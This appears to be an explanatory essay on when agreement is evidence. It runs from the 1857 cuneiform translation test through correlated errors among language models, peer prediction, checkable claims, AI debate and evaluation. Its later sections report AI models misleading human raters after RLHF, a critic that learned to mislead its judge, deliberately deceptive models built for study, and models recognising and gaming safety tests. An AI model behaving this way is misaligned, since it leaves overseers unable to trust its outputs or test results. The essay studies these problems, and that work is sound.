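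In March 1857 William Henry Fox Talbot, a pioneer of photography who had taken up Assyrian, sent the Royal Asiatic Society in London a sealed translation of a newly copied inscription of about 800 lines. Rawlinson was preparing his own translation. Talbot argued that if other scholars endorsed Rawlinson's version after reading it, doubters would attribute their agreement to his authority. The Society therefore asked Rawlinson, Hincks and Julius Oppert, a German-born scholar, for sealed translations too. Hincks had 18 days and finished 28 of the 54 paragraphs. Oppert, working from an imperfect copy, finished 21.

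The examiners opened the packets in May. All four translations described the campaigns and temples of a king called Tiglath-Pileser. In each, he defeats 20,000 men under five kings, then attacks a people who owed tribute to the god Ashur. The table shows some of the details.

| Detail | Rawlinson | Hincks | Talbot | Oppert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who owed tribute | Comukha | Qummukh | Kummikhi | Dummukh |
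| Storm god | Vul | Iv | Yem | Ao |
| Animals the king hunted | Wild buffaloes | Wild elephants | *Amsi* (left untranslated) | Not attempted |
| A country he conquered | Muzri | Muçur | Egypt | Not attempted |

*Amsi* does mean elephants, so Hincks was right and nobody agreed with him. Elsewhere, Rawlinson's "300 fugitive heretics" were female slaves in Hincks's version.

The agreement persuaded people because it answered the objection about the 393,216 readings. If the rules had allowed a reader to find any meaning, the four readers would have found four different stories. Some of the matches were weaker evidence than others. One examiner noted that the scribe had written the numbers with number signs, so reading them did not test the sounds assigned to the signs. Three translators read a list of 39 countries in much the same way. Horace Wilson, the Society's president, counted at most three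 real differences. His count was lenient, since one reader had Elammi, Huzula, Sheshe and Likkuna where another had Numi, Ubatu, Tarsha and Tarkhuna.

Wilson also acknowledged that the names matched partly because all four translators used the sound values that Hincks and Rawlinson had proposed for the signs. If those two had mistaken a sound, all four would have misread the same names in the same way. The shared story is better evidence, because wrong sounds would mostly have produced nonsense, and four people guessing at nonsense would probably have guessed differently. Hincks had also worked out many of the values from Persian kings' names in inscriptions that repeated the same text in a language scholars could already read.

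Two of the translators were less independent than the examiners believed. In 1854 a curator at the British Museum had sent Rawlinson 12 pages from Hincks's private notebooks, including translations and notes on his method. Nobody knows whether Rawlinson used them, but his translation and Hincks's were the most alike of the four. The examiners pointed out that these two had studied the script longest, which may fully explain the similarity.

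Elena Torres Torres of the Autonomous University of Madrid dates the official acceptance of the decipherment to 29 May 1857, the date of the examiners' joint report. But in that report the examiners wrote that they "pronounce no judgment whatever" on how Hincks and Rawlinson had found the sounds. They had compared the translations with one another, and agreement alone could not show that the rules were correct. The Society printed the versions side by side in *Comparative Translations* (1861) so that readers could judge for themselves.

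### How often an agreement is wrong

Suppose two solvers are each wrong on 30% of questions, and every question has ten wrong options. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. They choose the same wrong option in only a tenth of those joint errors, or 0.9% of all questions. The share of their agreements that are wrong is

**0.009 / (0.49 + 0.009) ≈ 2%**

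Now suppose one wrong option is tempting enough that both solvers choose it in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. They then agree on a wrong answer 5.4% of the time, and about 10% of their agreements are wrong. That share is higher if they also find the same questions hard. In the table, the second solver's agreement serves as a test of the first solver's answer.

| How the solvers make mistakes | Both wrong | Agreements that are wrong | Likelihood ratio of an agreement |
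|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, spread over ten options | 9% | 2% | 23 |
| Same option in 60% of joint errors | 9% | 10% | 3.9 |
| Same option in 60%, and often on the same questions | 21% | 17% | 2.1 |

These solvers are usually right. When solvers are less likely to be right, fewer shared errors are enough to make their agreement worthless as evidence. Two solvers reading an undeciphered script, for example, might each have only a 1% chance of being right, so both would be right once in 10,000 attempts. If their wrong readings were scattered evenly over a million possibilities, 99% of matching pairs would still be right. But if they gave the same wrong reading in just 1% of the cases where both were wrong, 99% of matching pairs would be wrong.

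### Language models make the same mistakes

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so using several of them does not guarantee independent answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 exam questions with four options, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions that mostly had ten. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

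More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them, but such a close match is hard to explain without one. Asking models from two companies may therefore not produce two independent answers.

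Raw agreement can be misleading, because two accurate models will agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

**CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

The expected agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The two solvers in the example would agree 49.9% of the time if they were independent, which gives a CAPA of 0. In the last row of the table they agree 73.6% of the time, which gives 0.47. The full measure also uses the probability a model assigns to each option, so an answer chosen by a narrow margin counts differently from a confident one.

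Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In weak-to-strong training, a strong student model gained more from a weak teacher whose mistakes differed from its own.

Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two solvers were each wrong 30% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 would make both wrong on about 21% of questions, as in the last row of the table.

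The effective number of independent judges in a panel of n, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, is

**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

At a correlation of 0.56, three judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Ten weaker, openly available judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. Adding five of the weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so extra independence does not always make up for lower accuracy.

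Some of the shared errors may be errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer will both be marked wrong and appear to share a mistake. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the reference labels at random and found that the correlation among their ten weaker judges barely changed. This result is less reassuring for the leading models, which were marked wrong so rarely that a few bad labels could account for much of their overlap.

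Larger panels have not solved the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous votes were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. "Right" meant agreeing with most of 100 human annotators, and people disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

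A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Fifteen models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best one scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but without an answer key nobody could tell which one was right.

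### When one model judges another

A model that grades answers without a key can do little more than compare them with its own. Kim and colleagues used the judge's own answers as the key and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves.

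Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine judges graded the written answers of 39 models. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, 51% to 41%. Averaged across the judges, the correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because better models resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

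This is a serious problem for superhuman claims. Suppose a model correctly proposes an unexpected cause of liver scarring, and the judge learned from the same papers that led specialists to overlook it. The judge may reject the true proposal and accept a familiar false one. If that happened often enough, the likelihood ratio would fall below 1, and the judge's approval would be evidence against a claim.

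Investigators can reduce the problem by first measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer on solved questions. They can also give the solvers different evidence. For example, two teams could each work out values for the Indus signs from a separate half of the seals. If the values matched, the match could not be due to an accident in one set of seals. But if both teams used Claude, the values could still match because both teams' work drew on the same theories about early Tamil in Claude's training data.

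### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Rewarding people or models for agreeing encourages them to give the answer they expect from everyone else. *Peer prediction* tries to reward honesty instead, by scoring a report by how well it helps predict other people's reports. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a method in 2005 that requires the organiser to know the respondents' prior beliefs. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, avoids that requirement. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses Prelec's method to train a language model.

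Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The main part of the score is

**information score = ln(share who gave the answer / average share predicted for it)**

An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than the group predicted, where the group's prediction is the geometric mean of the respondents' predictions. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so respondents have no reason to distort them.

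Suppose many biologists have each watched one exchange of a certain whale coda and must report whether it looked friendly. They all know that such exchanges look friendly either 60% or 20% of the time, and they consider the two equally likely. Someone who saw a friendly exchange now thinks 60% is more likely and expects half the group to report "friendly", while someone who saw an unfriendly one expects a third to.

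If the true figure is 60% and everyone is honest, 60% report "friendly" but the average prediction is only about 43%. "Friendly" then scores ln(0.60/0.425), or 0.34, and "unfriendly" scores −0.34. If the true figure is 20%, "friendly" scores −0.59 and "unfriendly" 0.24. The biologists don't know which figure is true, but they can weigh the two cases by what they saw:

| What the biologist saw | Expected score for "friendly" | Expected score for "unfriendly" |
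|---|---|---|
| A friendly exchange | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| An unfriendly exchange | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Honest answers score higher in both rows, although nobody has checked the reports. This holds only if the biologists expect one another to be honest, start from the same beliefs, and made observations that are independent once the true figure is fixed. The group must also be large enough that one person's answer hardly changes the shares. Even then, the score rewards people for reporting what they believe, so if every biologist mistakes rough play for fighting, their honest reports will all be wrong.

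Collusion can defeat the method. If all the biologists agree to swap "friendly" and "unfriendly" in their answers and predictions, every score stays the same, because the formula does not depend on what the words mean. They could also all agree to answer "friendly" and to predict that everyone else will too. Each would then score zero. An honest group would do no better on average when the two parts of the score have equal weight, because the group's scores then always add up to zero.

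Mytsyk and colleagues used the score to discourage a model from changing its answers to please the user. They treated repeated answers from the same model as separate respondents, each with a prediction of the others' answers. After training without an answer key, the share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. A simpler rule that also rewards rarer answers more had the same effect, so the extra reward for rarity may matter more than Prelec's guarantee of honesty. Comparing repeated answers from one model cannot reveal a false belief that the model holds consistently.

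Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, compared different models and used another, often much smaller, model to do the predicting. Model A's score for helping to predict model B is

**log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)**

If seeing A's answer raises the predictor's probability for B's answer from 10% to 40%, A scores ln 4, or about 1.4. Under assumptions like Prelec's, honest answers give every model its highest expected score among the stable outcomes. If the models start from different beliefs, this guarantee can still hold approximately when the group is large and varied. The proofs cover a model that deceives alone, but not several models that cooperate to deceive.

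Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with these scores. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Small models that graded answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the predictor. One explanation is that a weak predictor cannot work out the answer itself, so it relies more on the other models' answers, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

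The method was much less reliable outside technical subjects. Its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Its reliability also depended on the other models in the group. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the models were deceptive. A much smaller predictor was less prone to this, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

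This failure can happen without any coordination between models. If several whale translation models had all learned to base their outputs on boat noise, each one's output would help predict the others'. They would score well without translating anything, and a model that ignored the boat and translated the whales correctly could score worse than all of them.

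## Claims that can be checked step by step

If two translators make the same mistake, comparing their translations won't reveal it. But some claims come with a recipe, calculation or argument whose steps a person can check without relying on anyone else's opinion. In the best cases, checking takes minutes, even when nobody had found the answer for decades.

### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

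Websites and phones use elliptic-curve cryptography to prove who they are and keep messages private. A US standard published in 2000 lists curves of the form

**y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)**

where p is a fixed prime number. A badly chosen b could make a curve easy to break. The standard therefore derives b from a *seed*, an arbitrary 160-bit number, using a *hash*, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. But the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which did not explain how it had picked them. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that suspicion was reasonable, because the agency did put a backdoor in a random number generator.

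Jerry Solinas of the NSA recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Nobody found the sentence, and Solinas died in 2023. In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude where the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from, without mentioning the joke. It found the answer in under half an hour, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

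Anyone can check this in four steps:

1. Start drand48 with a clock time, such as 871696354, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 UTC.
2. Take the output 20 bytes at a time. Each group of 20 bytes is a candidate seed.
3. Hash each candidate and discard it if the resulting curve breaks the standard's rules.
4. Compare the survivors with the published seeds.

The 1,842nd candidate from that clock time is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote a separate program to repeat the procedure. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) lists ten published seeds recovered from six clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

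A wrong recipe would almost never pass this test. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so a search of the first 10,000 candidates after each second would have about a 1 in 2 × 10³⁶ chance of hitting one particular 160-bit seed by luck. The reasoning is the same as for unicity distance. The recipe must reproduce all 1,600 bits of the ten seeds exactly, while choosing six clock times and ten positions takes fewer than 300 bits. Assigning one of 26 letters to each of 419 Indus signs takes 1,970 bits, and the seals constrain those choices far more loosely.

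The procedure also produces 11 valid seeds that the NSA did not publish. Valsorda found no good reason for the omissions, and someone could in principle have chosen among the valid seeds. But even if the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about a billion options (30 bits). The best-known proposal for how it might have planted a weakness needed about a trillion times as many options (about 70 bits).

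The origin of the seeds was a lost historical fact, like the meaning of an Indus seal. But experts could confirm the answer as soon as they saw it, so it was not a superhuman claim.

### Counterexamples and proofs

Mathematics has the clearest examples of answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A *polynomial map* turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points very close together always land in different places. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that a map whose determinant is a non-zero constant can always be undone, so no two points, however far apart, land in the same place.

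In July 2026 a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that this is false in three dimensions. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map in full. The last of its three outputs is

**2x − 3x²y − x³z**

At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) this equals 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and at (0, 0, −1/4) it is also 0. The other two outputs also match, so the map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0) and therefore cannot be undone.

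The last step is to check that the determinant equals −2 everywhere. This takes a short calculation, but even a spot check would be strong evidence, and unlike most tests, its chance of passing a wrong answer can be calculated precisely. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18. If it were not constant, the chance of it equaling −2 at a point with coordinates picked at random from a million integers would be at most 18 in a million. For two independently picked points, the chance of it equaling −2 at both would be at most about three in ten billion.

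Finding the map was much harder. Tao points out that 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, but a typical polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would therefore be very unlikely to succeed.

A single counterexample can refute a general mathematical statement, but proving the statement true usually takes a long argument, and expert readers sometimes miss a gap. Mathematicians can avoid relying on readers by writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The kernel is short enough for specialists to examine closely, and they can write a second checker to compare with it.

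A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose someone writes the Jacobian conjecture in Lean but allows any number system, when mathematicians intend only systems like the complex numbers. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the map x + x² has derivative 1 + 2x, which equals 1. It sends both 0 and 1 to 0, so it can't be undone. The kernel would correctly accept this refutation of the formal statement, but it wouldn't disprove the real conjecture. Lean's conventions can cause similar mismatches. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers.

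Reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading a proof. Mathematicians can also test the definitions on examples whose answers they know. But a formal checker cannot help much with a whale translation. It could verify that a conclusion follows from "this coda means dive", but someone would have to assume that premise.

### How debate is meant to work

*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes debate between two AI models in an attempt to make claims without certificates almost as easy to judge as claims with them. The hope is that each exchange narrows the dispute until it depends on a question the human judge can settle.

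Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model, the critic, says that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The critic replies that a library function used in one step doesn't work as claimed. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the documentation describes a different version from the one installed. The judge can look up the installed version in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

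The narrowing can be very fast. Suppose one debater, Alice, reports the result of a million-step calculation and the other, Bob, disputes it. Alice states the value halfway through, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left for the judge to work out by hand. Honesty is meant to be the winning strategy because if Alice's result is wrong, at least one half always contains a mistake that a competent Bob can point to, and if it is right and she reports every value honestly, he has nothing to point to.

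Irving and colleagues compared debate with results in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A judge working alone can solve only problems that have a quick method. With one untrusted adviser, the judge can also confirm a "yes" answer if the adviser supplies a certificate, such as a setting that makes a logical formula true. With two competing advisers, the judge can solve far more problems, such as whether White can force a win within 40 moves in a game like chess. With 30 choices at each move, there are about 10⁵⁹ possible games, but if the advisers play the two sides perfectly, the judge only has to watch one game and see who wins.

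In theory, a debate can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the computer would need an extremely long time. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the last step right, neither of which is guaranteed in practice. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge has to inspect surprisingly few bits of a debate to reach the right decision.

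### What judges gain in practice

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Some of this gain came from the debaters quoting the story.

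Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on more kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, as in mathematics and logic, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Recent work has begun to explain when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution, a second copy of that model agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judge whether it was right. The table shows how much the judge's score changed compared with consultancy. The score averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones.

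| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic in those pairings was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the arguments. These differences plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique rather than from further rebuttals.

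People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. They chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but stayed at about 50% with consultancy.

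The percentages for debate correspond to 38 and then 53 of 92 judges, so the true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. If judges are right 57.6% of the time, and equally often on true and false statements, a true statement is only about 1.4 times as likely as a false one to get a favourable verdict. Groups of judges whose votes were weighted and combined did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

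AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, though this could be due to chance. Some weak judges may do better when the two sides cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3 points better when the models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

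Debate can also help train a model when nobody supplies correct answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. At its best point in training, the model got 72.6% of problems right when the judge saw only its solutions and 74.7% when a critic also argued against them. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it learned to mislead the judge.

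All these tasks had known answers. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without them.

### Arguments with no flaw that anyone can find

The halving procedure works only if Bob can tell which half contains the mistake. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can locate the error. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020 after it arose in practice debates.

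Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test shows the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he can only guess which. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten more, and he has to guess again. Bob's chance of guessing correctly every time until he reaches a factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so Alice almost certainly wins with a false claim.

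In this example, the judge could run the fast test. The danger lies in arguments about subjects that have no such test. Di Mino's reading of Linear A, which proposes 408 translations, presents a similar difficulty. A specialist may be confident that the list as a whole is wrong, yet find a possible excuse for each translation.

One solution is to require the debaters to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part. That gives up most of the savings that debate promised. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, called *prover-estimator debate*, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

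1. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question the judge can answer.

Alice earns points along the way for exposing inconsistencies in Bob's probabilities. In the last round the judge's verdict decides the reward:

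**Alice's reward = direction × (verdict − Bob's probability)**

The verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false, and the direction is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if Alice said "too high".

In a simplified case, there are ten ranges and a judge who could check any one of them. Bob says that each range is 90% likely to contain no factor, but that one of the ten almost certainly does. Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the range has no factor and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it has the factor and she loses 0.9. She gains nothing on average, so Bob has defeated the false argument without knowing where the flaw is.

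The cost is that Bob can defeat some true arguments in the same way. The proof that an honest Alice can win therefore needs two assumptions. First, Alice must be able to answer every smaller question that the argument raises. Second, the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

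**chance that the conclusion fails ≤ ρ × ε**

where ρ is a modest number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. Even if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless, the majority would not be reversed. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about what the majority found. In an argument with 100 steps that all have to be right, a 1% doubt about each step could add up to certainty that one of them is wrong. The protocol cannot tell a correct argument of that kind from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both.

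For an argument three levels deep with ρ = 4, guaranteeing 95% accuracy also requires each assumption to fail on no more than about one question in 25,600. The bound on Bob's computing effort is about 80 million times higher for ten parts than for two. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which three researchers found and corrected before joining as co-authors.

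### Whale calls and seals

Debate works best for disputes about the Indus seals when the judge can check what a weak argument rests on. Suppose one model defends Raj's Tamil reading and another attacks it. The critic could say that the same code also reads the seals in Japanese, and the judge could run the code to check. A few exchanges like this could have shown how weak the evidence was before the preprint appeared.

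Decipherments can also be compared by how much of each would survive if one part were wrong. Ventris's values for Linear B produce sensible Greek on many tablets, so scholars could abandon several of the translations without losing the rest. Parpola's reading of the fish sign as "star" depends on four assumptions all being right: the sign depicts a fish, the language is related to Tamil, the carver intended the pun on *min*, and there was some reason to mention a star on the seal. If each assumption had an independent 80% chance of being right, the whole reading would have a 41% chance.

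But critics cannot refute a wrong reading that fits the inscriptions and everything else scholars know as well as the correct one does. If there are 100 such wrong readings, even a perfect debate will rule out none of the 101 candidates, and each will have about a 1% chance of being right if none was more plausible beforehand. Mahadevan's sea nymph and Parpola's star may be two of these candidates. A judge forced to choose between them would have to rely on eloquence or prior belief, so a sensible protocol would allow the verdict "nobody knows". The proofs about debate do not cover this situation, because they assume that a judge can answer the questions that the argument finally depends on.

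A debate between two models over whether a whale coda means "let's go for a dive" would soon come down to how resting whales respond when they hear it. Neither model has the data to answer that, and more argument won't produce it, but the debate would have identified a playback experiment that could.

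## When the model can adapt to the test

An AI system that interprets sperm whale codas or Indus seals can adapt to the test of its claims, which the whales and the seal carvers can't do. Its developers may train it on the test score, or it may recognise the test and behave differently during it. Either way, wrong answers can pass much more often than the testers measured when they tried the test out.

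### When the score becomes the target

Suppose an AI system answers 10,000 questions and gets 100 right. A test passes every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones, so 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones pass, and about a third of the passes are right. Now suppose the developers optimise the system against the test until half of its wrong answers pass, without teaching it any more right ones:

**100 / (100 + 4,950) ≈ 2%**

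Nobody has changed the test, but its likelihood ratio has fallen from 50 to 2.

This takes little optimisation. If a system can keep trying wrong answers until one passes, and each has an independent 2% chance of passing, 35 attempts will get a wrong answer through about half the time. Raghavendra's search for letter values beat the dictionary test in the same way. Training against the test can remove the need for repeated attempts, because the system learns what passes and can produce it the first time.

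Economists call this general problem *Goodhart's law*: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Optimising for a test does no harm if being right is the easiest way to pass. If the same training had taught the system to answer 5,000 of the questions correctly, two-thirds of the passes would be right even though half the wrong answers passed. But nobody knows how to train a whale translator to be right, while a language model can already write plausible English.

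### Training on people's approval

Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's outputs, a second model called the *reward model* learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the chatbot towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

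The study used two small models that are now long out of date. One chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs, and training rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each program. People then judged the outputs without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they could run the programs.

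| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments about such stories | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest checks | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

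The outputs were hardly more correct after training than before. In the first row, people ended up wrong more often than chance. Even if they had approved every correct answer, the likelihood ratio of their approval would have been at most 2.4 before training and 1.5 after. The model had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the story, and the programming model wrote faulty code that still passed the evaluators' own checks.

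These numbers are probably too high for ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The model being trained saw so little of the story that it could only guess on 86% to 88% of the questions. They reran the experiment in the second row with the full story and a newer model that wrote out its reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the experiments in the other two rows, and they don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

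Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. That defence is weak when the questions are about a story that the researchers could have supplied in full, but much stronger for superhuman claims, because nobody rating a whale translation can check what the whale meant. The original setup may therefore be a better guide to training a whale translator than to training a chatbot. Even with limited information, misleading answers are not inevitable. When Chandna and colleagues again withheld most of the story but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

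### Models that recognise a test

A model can also pass a test that wasn't used in its training by recognising the test and behaving better during it. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported on it in December 2026. In 96% of runs of one test in the report, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

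A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on that possibility. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an AI agent it was being evaluated did not significantly change its results on safety tests. Telling it what the test measured did change them, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. All six models they studied did worse on the tests than in comparable real use, so awareness can also make a model look worse than it is.

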